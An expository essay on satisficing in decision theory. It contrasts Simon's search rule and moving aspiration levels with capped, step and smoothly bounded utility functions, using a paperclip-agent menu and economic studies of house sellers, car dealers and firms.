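# What satisficing means: an aspiration level or a utility function that flattens out

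## Utility, expected utility and the idea of enough

To satisfice is to choose something good enough, whether or not it is the best option. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and people who think about how artificial agents might behave all use the word, but they don't all mean the same kind of agent. A short exchange in March 2015 on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality, illustrates the difference. Stuart Armstrong described a satisficer as an agent that seeks a certain level of expected utility, which roughly means that it wants a plan whose possible results are good enough on average by its own standards. A commenter took a satisficer to be an agent whose "utility for a thing flattens out", and doubted that the quantity in Armstrong's definition was utility at all.

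These are different agents. Suppose each wants paperclips and already has enough. The commenter's agent has no use for another paperclip, so it gives up nothing it wants by leaving one on the table. Armstrong's agent may know of a plan that is better by its own standards and still not pursue it, because its current plan is good enough. Armstrong had been writing about such agents since *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), one of several of his posts listed on the forum's *Satisficer* index page.

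Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, gave "satisfice" its modern sense. In a 1956 paper he wrote that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, "optimize". Garg (2018), in *satisfice*, takes the word for a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", and notes that it had appeared as early as 1561 as a synonym of "satisfy". Simon had published the idea a year before the word, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), where the chooser sorts pay-offs into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and looks for an option with a satisfactory pay-off. The aspiration level is the point that divides the two. Simon recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), that he took this notion from psychologists such as Kurt Lewin.

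Simon's dictionary definition of satisficing is broader than his model. *Satisficing* (2018), his entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, which the publisher reissued after his death, defines it as choosing an option that meets or exceeds specified criteria but need not be unique or the best. The definition doesn't specify what the criteria measure. They might concern money, paperclips or the agent's own utility, and much of the later disagreement is about which it should be.

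### From an ordering to a scale

In decision theory, utility is a number that represents preference, so an option with higher utility is by definition one the agent prefers. A utility function u assigns each option a number so that u(A) is no greater than u(B) exactly when the agent finds B at least as preferable as A. For a finite set of options, such a function exists whenever the agent can compare every pair and its comparisons never form a cycle.

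Utilities are ordinal when they represent only a ranking, so that the order of the numbers matters but their sizes do not. Someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff would represent this ranking, and so would 1, 2 and 300. Simon remarked in 1955 that an ordering would be enough for many purposes, though he assumed a richer scale to keep his exposition simple.

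Ordinal utilities stop being useful once outcomes depend on chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. One gamble offers even odds of outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another offers even odds of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. If the best outcome is labelled 10 instead of 5, the agent's ranking of the four outcomes stays the same, but the averages become 3 and 5, and the second gamble looks better.

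Ranking gambles requires a cardinal scale, on which the distances between the numbers matter as well as their order. The usual way to build one is to ask the traveller about gambles. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1. The traveller chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. We vary the probability until the traveller is indifferent between the two. If that happens when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

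This procedure already assumes that the worth of a lottery is its expected utility: the average of the possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. For a lottery that yields outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

EU = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

For the traveller's lottery this comes to 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, the same as the utility of Bangkok. The choice of 0 and 1 for the endpoints was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have to be 4, which is again three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Cardinal utilities are like temperatures in that the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, and changing them leaves every comparison between lotteries the same.

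### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave an argument for ranking lotteries by their average utility rather than, for example, by their worst possible outcome. They started from preferences, without assuming utility, and set out four conditions, or axioms, on how an agent ranks lotteries.

Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. But it is not obvious that a person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

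Transitivity requires that if an agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A. The standard defence is the money pump. An agent that will swap A for B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C, will pay a little to swap C back for A. It then has A again, but less money, and a trader can repeat the cycle.

Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, the agent finds some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B. This rules out outcomes so bad, or so good, that no probability could offset them. Many people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, accepting a small risk of death, even though they feel that no such risk is worth taking for ten dollars.

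Independence is the condition that matters most in arguments about satisficing. It requires that an agent that finds B at least as good as A also finds "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as good as "A with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is. The part that two lotteries share should not affect how the agent ranks them.

People break this rule even when they are being careful. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the 1950s. In a version with a hundred numbered tickets, the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between a lottery in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing in each. Many of the same people choose the $2,500 lottery. But the second pair of options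 is the first pair with the same 66 tickets changed from $2,400 to nothing in both. If the utility of nothing is 0, taking the certain money in the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and taking the $2,500 lottery in the second implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both choices.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Their theorem takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage proved a related result in 1954 for agents that must rely on their own beliefs about what is likely.

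The theorem places no limit on what an agent may like. It concerns the agent's preferences, and predicting what the agent does requires a further assumption. That assumption holds for a maximiser, which is an agent that chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Some economists think no further assumption is needed, because they regard preferences as nothing more than patterns of choice. On their view, an agent cannot turn down what it prefers, since whatever it picks counts as preferred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a judgement that explains choices, which at least leaves room to ask whether an agent could judge one option better and pick another.

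### Two things called utility

The word "utility" also has an older, more ordinary meaning, and the two are easy to confuse. Economists who write about social welfare often add up people's utilities, meaning their wellbeing, or what is good for them. In the theory of choice, the same economists use the word for the value of a function that represents preferences. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, traces a number of mistakes to this double use. The founders of the modern theory knew of the danger. *Expected utility* (2002) reports that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that their cardinal scale had any normative significance, and that Savage warned readers not to confuse it with the older notion of utility in situations without risk, which he thought almost obsolete.

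The LessWrong article *utility function* compares a certain $1,000,000 with a 50% chance of $2,000,010 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth $1,000,005 on average, yet most people would take the certain million. Their choice can be consistent because the second million may be worth less to them than the first. For example, if the utilities of nothing, one million and two million are about 0, 1 and 1.2, the certain million has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble only 0.6.

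From here on, "utility" always has the preference sense. A goodness scale, such as dollars, paperclips or somebody's welfare, measures how good an outcome is in some respect, but does not by definition determine what the agent prefers. An agent can have diminishing returns on a goodness scale, as people do with money, but not on utility, because utility is the unit for measuring those returns.

"I have enough" is therefore ambiguous. Someone who says it about money may mean that more money would add nothing they want, which is a fact about how their utility depends on a goodness scale, or that they would prefer to have more but will not pursue it. The second meaning is much stranger if "prefer" has its technical sense than if it means only that more money would be better in some respect, and writers on satisficing have not always made clear which they intend.

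### Four agents and a choice of paperclips

People use "satisficer" to mean four different kinds of agent. Simon's is a search satisficer, which examines options in turn and takes the first that meets its aspiration level. The commenter's is a capped maximiser, which chooses the option with the highest expected utility, but whose utility rises with some quantity up to a point and is flat beyond it. Armstrong's is a threshold satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility is at least a fixed number. Some philosophers mean an agent that knowingly turns down a better option because a lesser one is good enough.

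An example shows how much these agents differ. A paperclip-making agent, a stock figure in LessWrong discussions, has a target of 9 paperclips and four options.

| Option | What it yields | Expected number of paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| S | 9 for certain | 9 |
| M | 8 for certain | 8 |
| G | a 90% chance of 20, otherwise none | 18 |
| L | a one-in-a-million chance of a billion, otherwise none | 1,000 |

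S meets the target exactly and M misses it by one. G usually overshoots it, but one time in ten it leaves the agent with nothing. L will almost certainly leave the agent with nothing.

The simplest agent to test on this menu is a plain maximiser, whose utility is the number of paperclips. Its expected utilities, shown in the last column, are 0.9 × 20 = 18 for G and 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000 for L, so it chooses L. The target of 9 plays no part in the decision. The four axioms don't require an agent to value paperclips this way, since they also allow a utility function that bends or levels off. But an agent that values each paperclip as much as the last would turn down 999 guaranteed paperclips to keep its one-in-a-million chance at a billion. It would switch to G only if that chance fell below 18 in a billion, or about one in 56 million.

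## Searching until something is good enough

The plain maximiser could choose L because it had a table of every option, every outcome, a probability for each outcome and a single number to rank them by. Simon's case for satisficing starts from the fact that people seldom have such a table. In 1955 he set out what the usual theory requires of a chooser. It must foresee every possible consequence of each action. It must attach a definite pay-off to each outcome and rank all the pay-offs consistently. It must also know either which outcome each action will bring or how probable each outcome is. In his Nobel lecture Simon added that it must know all the actions open to it.

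Simon traced his doubts to a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934-5. The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds together and argued constantly about how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. According to the economics books Simon had read, they should have balanced the return from spending a little more on maintenance against the return from spending a little more on supervision. They couldn't, because nobody could measure what either kind of spending produced. The two managers didn't even agree on what a playground was. One saw a patch of green in a crowded city, and the other saw a place where children could play with adult guidance.

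Simon saw no evidence that people facing a choice of any complexity perform the calculations the theory describes, or even that they could, although he allowed that the unconscious might be better at them than the conscious mind. His alternative started the study of bounded rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this field as a wide range of accounts of effective behaviour that depart from perfect rationality.

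Full knowledge would not always help. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) point out in *Satisficing: Integrating Two Traditions* that a chess player knows all the rules, but there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games. They add that Savage himself placed problems of this kind outside expected utility theory. The economist Reinhard Selten (2011) went further in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*. He argued that people cannot be maximisers at all, because checking a body of preferences or probability judgements for consistency is an NP-complete problem, and no known method for such problems stays fast as they grow. This seems too strong. An agent's preferences can be consistent without the agent ever having checked them, and a problem that is hard in general may be easy in the cases that come up.

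### Simon's rule

Simon proposed a procedure that needs much less. The agent gives each satisfactory outcome a pay-off of 1 and each unsatisfactory one 0. (Using these two values as a utility function gives a different kind of agent.) The agent then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. If it examines actions one at a time, it takes the first that meets this condition.

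For the paperclip agent, an outcome is satisfactory if it has at least 9 paperclips. S passes because it always yields 9, and M falls one short. G and L fail because each can leave the agent with nothing. The probabilities don't matter, so G's one-in-ten chance of nothing rules it out just as L's near certainty of nothing does. The agent will take S even if it examines the other three options first, and if it comes to S first, it will never find out that L exists.

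An agent that finds an action by this rule is sure of a satisfactory outcome. But if S carried even a one-in-a-million risk that the machine would jam, S would fail the test too, and the agent would have no action left to choose. Almost any real action could go wrong somehow, so in practice the agent has to ignore some possible outcomes.

A 1953 draft of the paper, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, contains two looser rules. Under one, the agent accepts any action whose average pay-off reaches a fixed number, which is close to Armstrong's definition of a satisficer more than half a century later. Under the other, the agent accepts any action whose chance of falling short is small enough. With a tolerance of one in ten, the agent would accept G under this second rule. Unlike Simon's main rule, both require probabilities, and he left both out of the published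 version.

The main rule also saves the agent from studying most of its options closely, because it has to find out more only about actions that seem like they might lead to a satisfactory outcome. Simon compared this with planning a wartime mobilisation. Checking that a plan stays within the available labour and steel is one problem, and finding the best such plan is another. If the planners require only that the plan achieve some minimum, they can check that minimum as one more limit and skip the second problem.

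Simon's main example was chess. At the twentieth move, White has in mind some clearly won positions about ten moves ahead, and picks a move that seems to lead to one of them. White then works through Black's replies. If a reply leads to another position that White can see is winning, White adds it to the set of satisfactory positions. If a reply gets Black out of trouble, White drops the move and tries another. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal lines of play, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines in each position.

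The estimate is rough, and the positions may make the method look better than it is. In the draft Simon calls them "combinations", a chess term for sequences of forcing moves, to which the opponent has few replies worth considering. Much of the saving must also have come from knowing which move to try first, which the rule doesn't cover. Simon did say that the method works only if a player can recognise a good share of the won positions as won.

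Simon's 1956 paper applied the idea to a much simpler creature, an organism that can find what it needs to stay alive with very little calculation. In a passage from his autobiography, reproduced in *Simon's Models of My Life* (Collins, 2012), Simon compares satisficing to natural selection, which predicts only that survivors will be "fit enough". But he explains this as fitter than their losing competitors, which makes the standard relative to rivals, so a creature whose rivals kept improving would need an aspiration level that rose.

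### How the level moves

The rule so far doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a satisfactory action, or that there will be only one. If the paperclip agent wanted to be certain of getting 30 paperclips, none of the available actions would be satisfactory. If it wanted 5, both S and M would be.

Simon's answer was that the aspiration level changes with experience. It rises when the agent finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it doesn't. An agent that starts at 30 will lower its level until it reaches 9 and S passes. One that starts at 5 and keeps finding satisfactory options will raise its level, and once the level is above 8, only S can pass. G and L might each yield nothing, so they pass only if the level falls to zero.

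Simon called this a vague principle and said it could be made exact in several ways. Artinger and colleagues reduce it to a simple loop. The agent sets an aspiration level and searches until it finds an option that meets that level. If it finds none within a fixed period, it changes the level by a particular amount and searches again.

An agent that finds nothing satisfactory can also search for more options instead of lowering its standards, and Simon thought of persistence as the tendency to do this. He gave some students and friends a problem in which one option would lead to either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they couldn't compute. They were reluctant to limit themselves to the options he gave them, and tried to invent others that depended less on the event.

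Someone selling a house can use a moving aspiration level without knowing much about the market. The seller starts with a high acceptance price, watches the offers, and adjusts the price until an offer meets it. Simon also worked out the acceptance price that would bring in the most money on average, but calculating it would require the seller to know the probability of every possible offer on each future day.

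Used-car dealers behave much like Simon's seller. Artinger and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Artinger and Gigerenzer found that virtually all dealers in an online market started with a high price and lowered it at fixed intervals, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. This is why two nearly identical cars at the same dealership can have different prices if one has been there longer. Dealers in densely populated areas with more competition cut their prices sooner, as one would expect if they can tell sooner from an unsold car that its price is too high.

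A standard economic model, in which each seller's price is the best response to everyone else's, also fits the average and spread of prices in this market. But it fails to predict how a dealer changes a price over time, which Simon's procedure does predict. Someone who looked only at market averages could therefore have missed the evidence for satisficing.

The aspiration level doesn't always change. In another study by the same three researchers, a fixed target for hours or income fitted most taxi drivers' decisions to end a shift better than either of two utility models did. The drivers did not seem to adjust these targets from day to day.

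### The $25,000 offer

Simon himself raised the objection that a two-valued pay-off seems to leave out something the seller cares about. If the seller regards anything over $15,000 as satisfactory, offers of $16,000 and $25,000 both have a pay-off of 1, though a rational seller would prefer $25,000.

His first answer was that the seller may not have both offers at once. Offers often come one after another, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. When the $16,000 offer arrives, the $25,000 offer is only something that might turn up later. If several good offers arrive on the same day, Simon's seller takes the highest. The aspiration level therefore settles whether to sell today or wait, while the ordinary preference for more money settles which of today's buyers gets the house. (His second answer was that two values might be a fair approximation for a seller to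 whom extra money soon matters much less, which makes the seller more like a capped maximiser.)

This answer works for the case it describes, since the seller never turns down $25,000 in favour of $16,000, but it doesn't show that $15,000 was a sensible level to set. That level would be too low in a town where someone offers $25,000 every other week. The seller's only protection there is that the level should rise as good offers keep coming, which is little help to someone who has one house to sell and accepts the first good offer.

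Simon later said that "best so far" summed up his idea better than "good enough", according to Artinger and colleagues. With a fixed level and a single scale such as price, the first offer that is good enough is also the best so far, because every earlier offer fell below the level. The two can differ when the level falls. A seller who refuses $14,500, lowers the acceptance price to $14,000 and then takes $14,200 has accepted an offer that is good enough by the new standard but worse than the earlier one, which is no longer available.

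### A rule for when to stop

The philosopher David Schmidtz bases his account of satisficing on search. In *Rationality within Reason* (1992), he grants that if an agent has already ranked its options, it is hard to see the point of choosing a worse one, even a satisfactory one. More often, though, we have to look for our options and judge them as we go. Satisficing is then a stopping rule, under which the agent stops looking once it finds something good enough.

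In his example, you walk along a cafeteria line looking for a meal that is nutritionally balanced and reasonably tasty. If you are satisficing, you take the first meal that is adequate on both counts. If you are optimising, you carry on until the line ends or you run out of time, and then take the best meal you have seen. Either rule might lead you to the same meal, but for different reasons, since a satisfactory meal may not be the best one and even the best may not be satisfactory.

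In a 2011 laboratory experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin, which Artinger and colleagues review, people stopped searching in much this way. Participants had to work out each option's value from a string of positive and negative numbers, and to show at every moment which option they preferred. They switched to better options as they found them, and stopped searching when one exceeded their aspiration level. Because the experimenters could see every choice along the way and not only the last, they had some evidence of why the search ended.

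Schmidtz argues for stopping early because people have many goals, and the time and effort they put into one are not available for the others. Someone looking for a house can keep time and effort for their other goals by setting a time limit, say a month, and taking the best house they see within it. Or they can limit how good a house they insist on by setting an aspiration level, and stop when they find a house that meets it. Most of the people Schmidtz asked preferred the first method, but they didn't think the second was irrational.

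He suspected that the second works better for people who know exactly what they want. Someone with only a vague idea of a good house does better by looking around for a while and taking the one they like best. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had made a list of desirable features and resolved to take the first house with at least 85% of them. The first house he looked at scored 85%, so he bought it, and he was still living there when Schmidtz wrote.

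Another buyer with Rosenberg's luck might have hesitated. Schmidtz imagines someone who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes. This buyer might reasonably stop, or might decide that the standard was too pessimistic and raise it. Conversely, a buyer who planned to take the best house available within a month may, after two disappointing weeks, lower their hopes and take the first house that meets the new standard.

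All this makes satisficing a means to something else. Schmidtz calls the best result in one part of life a local optimum and the best result for life as a whole a global optimum. He thinks a person aiming at a global optimum will satisfice about many things. This explains why a sensible person doesn't spend years choosing a house, but it gives no reason to be content with a life that is merely good enough when a better one is on offer.

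### Raising several levels in turn

Selten worked out the moving aspiration level in more detail. He and Heinz Sauermann published their theory in German in 1962, and Selten (1996) presented an English version in *Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, which he called a general model of non-optimising behaviour. In this model, the agent has several goals, each with its own scale of levels, and no formula for trading one goal against another.

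In his 2011 lecture, Selten describes a firm that cares about profit and market share. Suppose it starts with a target for each and can meet both at once. The firm raises the target for the more urgent goal by one step and checks whether it can meet the new pair. If it can, it adopts the new pair and reassesses which goal is more urgent, since that may have changed. If it can't, it tries raising the other target instead. When it can raise neither, it stops and carries out the plan that meets its current targets.

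Sometimes the firm's starting targets are out of reach, perhaps because it carried them over from a better year. It then lowers one of them step by step until the pair becomes feasible, and tries to raise the targets again from there. The final pair depends on the starting targets and on which goals the firm found urgent along the way. Another pair might have more profit and less market share, but the firm never considers whether it would prefer that pair.

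Selten's firm is more ambitious than the person in the cafeteria, who stops at the first adequate meal. It keeps raising its targets for as long as it can. If it had only one goal, and there were no gaps in the levels it could reach, it would climb to the highest feasible step, as a maximiser with that goal would. It isn't a maximiser because it has several goals and no common scale for them.

Selten and his colleagues tested the theory by having people run a simulated monopoly for fifty periods and paying them according to their total profit. The players knew which variables affected which, and where there were delays, but not how strong the effects were. They could choose their own goals and set targets, and the computer showed whether the targets were feasible and whether they could be improved. Players ended the period with more than one goal in 92% of cases. They mostly changed one target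 at a time, as the theory predicts, lowering it if the targets were out of reach and raising it if there was room. The most successful player made more than 94% of the maximum possible profit and had goals for profit, product quality and brand awareness in every period.

The software favored the theory by asking for targets and checking them, since this is most of the procedure. Players could still depart from it, for instance by changing several targets at once, but we learn more from the experiment about whether people can work this way than about whether they would think of it themselves. A second experiment is better evidence that the method is useful. Players ran a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. Some set goals, while others only decided how much to borrow and invest. As quiet periods went by, players without goals exposed themselves to larger and larger losses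 in a crisis, while those with goals kept their exposure steadier. Selten thought that setting goals made players notice that they had learned nothing about crises from the quiet periods.

### What the rule leaves open

Artinger and colleagues think the case for satisficing depends on what the agent can know. Under what they call risk, the agent knows all its options, their possible outcomes and the probabilities. Satisficing is then typically worse than optimising. Under uncertainty, the agent can't list everything that might happen, so it can't work out the best action, and the way to judge a procedure is to test it against others.

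Simple rules sometimes do better in such comparisons. Marketing staff often predict that a customer will buy again only if the last purchase was within a certain number of days. Across 60 sets of data on purchases and other recurring events, this rule predicted better than machine-learning methods that used far more information. Although the rule has a cut-off, it makes a forecast rather than searching for an acceptable action, so the result supports Simon's satisficing rule less than it supports his general point that ignoring information can help.

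The paperclip menu is a case of risk, since the table gives every outcome and its probability. Suppose the menu also had a fifth option, T, which yields 12 paperclips for certain. Both S and T would be satisfactory. Under Simon's rule, an agent that examines S first gets 9 paperclips and one that examines T first gets 12, even though both have full information. Simon admitted that he had no theory to predict the order in which, for example, a chess player examines moves. A house seller considers offers in the order buyers turn up, but the table doesn't determine the order in which an agent examines the options.

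The choice of 9 was also arbitrary. An aspiration level that changes with experience still needs a starting point, and the agent's experience may be a poor guide. Schmidtz knew of no precise way to say what counts as good enough. He noticed that people's standards tend to rise with their expectations, and thought this could be tragic because it can stop them from appreciating how well their lives are going.

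Once the agent can see S and T together, it has nothing left to search for. Simon's house seller would take the higher of two good offers made on the same day, and the equivalent choice here is T. The aspiration level can't decide between S and T, because both meet it. Schmidtz concludes that nobody can justify taking the worse of two satisfactory options by saying that it is satisfactory.

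## A utility function that flattens out

An agent with no use for a tenth paperclip doesn't need to justify choosing S over T. T's three extra paperclips would add nothing it wants, so S isn't the worse option. The main attraction of the capped maximiser is that it never has to turn down anything it would prefer.

A commenter on Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argued that an agent's contentment belongs only in its utility function. If utility keeps rising past 9 paperclips, the agent still prefers to have more, and only an outside rule holds it back. The commenter compared this to describing an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and is constrained by the law, but can suspend the law whenever he likes. The commenter thought a better description would include honesty among the things the man wants. Armstrong replied that the commenter's agent was just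 a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and the two agreed that they had been using "satisficer" for two different kinds of agent.

The commenter could have cited Simon's 1955 paper, which describes the search satisficer and, within the same few pages, an early version of the capped maximiser. This version appears in Simon's second answer to the objection about the $25,000 offer. If returns diminish strongly, the seller's utility curve is nearly level past some price, so a pay-off of 1 is a fair approximation for both $16,000 and $25,000.

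The approximation can also work below the aspiration level, because the seller can refuse low offers. Someone who refuses $10,000 and someone who refuses $14,900 both still have a house, so the two offers leave them in the same position. Simon notes that an economist would put the boundary at the price where the seller is indifferent between selling and not selling. The curve is then level at low prices, rises for a while and levels off again, and two values describe it well if the rise is short. If the seller couldn't refuse, diminishing returns would make the curve steepest at the bottom, and an offer of $14,900 would be worth almost as much as one of $15,000, even though Simon's pay-offs for them are 0 and 1.

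### Steps, caps and curves

Simon's rule required every possible outcome of an action to be satisfactory. An agent that averages his two values has a different rule. It has a step utility, which is 0 for any outcome below the aspiration level and 1 for any outcome at or above it. If an option reaches the level with probability p, its expected utility is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so maximising step utility is the same as maximising the chance of reaching the target. The economist Karl Borch proposed a model of this kind in 1968, in which a decision maker tries to make bankruptcy as unlikely as possible. As Artinger and colleagues note, this is equivalent to maximising Simon's step function. Averaging also removes a difficulty with Simon's rule, under which a one-in-a-million risk that the machine would jam was enough to rule out S. Here that risk only lowers the score of S from 1 to 0.999999.

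A cap is less abrupt. The function min(n, 9), meaning the smaller of n and 9, counts each paperclip equally up to the ninth and gives no credit for any after that. (The cap applies to the number of paperclips, and an agent that caps the expected number behaves quite differently.)

A utility function can also level off without ever becoming flat. One example is n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one paperclip, 9/10 for nine and just under 1 for a billion. The commenter thought of a function like this as the usual kind of bounded utility, and accepted the name "maximiser with cutoff" for an agent whose utility stops rising altogether.

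Here is how the three functions score the original menu.

| Option | Capped, min(n, 9) | Step at 9 | Smoothly bounded, n/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: 9 for certain | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| M: 8 for certain | 8 | 0 | 0.889 |
| G: 90% chance of 20 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.857 |
| L: one-in-a-million chance of a billion | 0.000009 | 0.000001 | just under 0.000001 |

Each function has its own unit, so only the order within a column matters. All three put S first and rate L close to zero, although the plain maximiser ranked L first. Once the prize is worth no more than 9 paperclips, a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth at most nine millionths of a paperclip. Making the prize larger would not help, because if having nothing has a utility of 0 and no outcome has a utility above 1, a gamble that pays off with probability p and otherwise yields nothing can't be worth more than p.

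M and L swap places between the first two columns because step utility is 0 for anything short of the target. M's eight paperclips are therefore worth 0, while L has some chance of reaching the target. If M and L were the only options, an agent with step utility would give up eight guaranteed paperclips for a one-in-a-million chance at a billion. The capped maximiser would keep the eight, which are worth eight ninths as much to it as reaching the target.

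Giving up eight paperclips for almost no chance of success can make sense, foolish as it seems, when falling slightly short is as bad as falling far short. Imagine a firm that owes $9 million tomorrow and has $8 million. If its owners will lose everything in a bankruptcy anyway, they may as well gamble the money, even at long odds. Their creditors would rather share the $8 million than risk getting nothing. Whether a step function fits therefore depends on whose utility it describes and what happens to them below the target.

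The smooth curve differs from the cap in two ways. It ranks M above G, because 8 paperclips already bring the agent so close to the upper bound on its utility that G's extra paperclips don't make up for a 10% risk of having none. It also ranks T, which yields 12 paperclips for certain, above S, with a utility of 12/13 against 9/10. An agent with this utility function cares very little about long shots, but it always prefers another paperclip, even though its utility is bounded.

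### A jump at the aspiration level

Artinger and colleagues find the step too coarse, since it seems odd for all outcomes above the aspiration level to have the same utility. Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, keep an ordinary utility function and add a bonus for success and a penalty for failure. The value of an option becomes

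V = EU + μ × P(success) − λ × P(failure)

where EU is the option's ordinary expected utility, and μ and λ are fixed numbers that measure how much success and failure matter to the agent in themselves.

Diecidue and van de Ven show that this is equivalent to maximising the expected value of a different utility function. That function adds μ to the utility of every outcome that counts as a success and subtracts λ from the utility of every other outcome, so it jumps by μ + λ at the aspiration level. Because every outcome is either a success or a failure, lowering μ and raising λ by the same amount lowers the utility of every outcome equally and leaves the ranking of options the same.

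A utility function for money can jump without violating the axiom of continuity, because the axiom concerns mixtures of lotteries. As the probability of a good outcome rises gradually, so does expected utility, even if the utility of money jumps. In *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure*, Alaoui and Penta (2022) assume all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and that more money is always better, and their theory still allows for jumps.

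They show that a jump makes a person seek risk when failure is likely and avoid it when success is likely. Suppose someone values each dollar equally, at one unit of utility, but gets an extra 10 units from having at least $9. A gamble that pays $10 with a probability of 25% and $8 otherwise is worth 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 8 = 11 units. Getting its average pay-off of $8.50 for certain is worth only 8.5 units, so this person gambles. If the chance of $10 rises to 75%, the gamble is worth 17 units, but getting its average pay-off of $9.50 for certain is worth 19.5, so the person takes the certain amount.

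A jump gives less protection against long shots than a cap does. Suppose the paperclip agent's ordinary utility is the number of paperclips, and it also has a jump at 9. The agent prefers S to L only if the jump is worth more than about 991 paperclips. If L offered a trillion paperclips instead of a billion, the jump would have to be about a thousand times as large. Diminishing returns help. If the agent's ordinary utility were the square root of the number of paperclips, it would value L at only about 0.03 before adding the jump, compared with 3 for S. But square roots also grow without limit, so the agent would still choose L if the prize were large enough. It would also choose T over S however large the jump was, because it still wants more paperclips after reaching its aspiration level.

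Evidence that people have such jumps is mixed. Alaoui and Penta cite a 2005 study by Payne that found evidence of one, later experiments that replicated the finding, and signs of one among marathon runners. But Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, looked for a jump at zero, the boundary between winning and losing money, and didn't find it in either of two experiments. Zero is a natural aspiration level, but people may have had different ones. Outside the laboratory, fund managers seem to treat a benchmark return as a threshold, but Alaoui and Penta point out that the managers' pay may jump there too, which could explain their behaviour even if their own utility rises smoothly.

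Economists still use these models. Bakó and Neszveda (2024), in *An aspirational perspective on the negative risk-return relationship*, try to explain why risky shares sometimes earn less than safe ones. Their model includes only the penalty for failure. This doesn't limit the model, because only the total jump in utility affects choices. Investors in the model demand a higher return from an asset that is more likely to fall short. But if an asset's pay-off is usually below the aspiration level, greater volatility can raise its chance of reaching that level, so investors may accept a lower return. Aristidou et al. (2025) also use aspirational utility to study investors, and connect it with goods that people can't divide. Someone with half the price of a car can't buy half a car, so the last dollar of the price may matter far more than the one before it.

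### The chance of meeting an unknown target

Step utility assumes a definite target. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, point out that people often don't have one. A government contractor may have exact specifications to meet, but a commercial firm has to guess what its customers will require. Bordley and LiCalzi therefore let the target be uncertain, and their agent chooses the option most likely to meet it.

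Suppose the paperclip agent needs either 5 or 9 paperclips, and thinks these equally likely. Four or fewer are certainly too few, 5 to 8 have an even chance of being enough, and 9 or more are certainly enough. The chance of meeting the target is therefore 1 for S, 0.9 for G, 0.5 for M and 0.000001 for L. M is no longer last, because 8 paperclips might now be enough. The options are in the same order as under the cap.

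The numbers 0, 1/2 and 1 work just like utilities in this calculation. In general, let U(x) be the probability that an outcome x meets the target. For an option that yields x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

P(the option meets the target) = p₁ × U(x₁) + p₂ × U(x₂) + …

which is the formula for expected utility. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, gave this reading of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, and Bordley and LiCalzi extended it to Savage's. The translation also works in reverse. Any utility function for money that never falls and has an upper and lower limit can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and then each utility can be read as the probability that an outcome meets some target.

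The capped and smooth paperclip functions differ in whether the agent's target has a highest possible value. An agent that thinks its target is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9 has a utility of min(n, 9)/9, which is the capped function in different units. It can finish because its target can't be higher than 9. An agent with utility n/(n + 1) behaves as if its target were 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/6, 3 with probability 1/12, and so on without end, so after making 9 paperclips it still sees a one-in-ten chance that it needs more.

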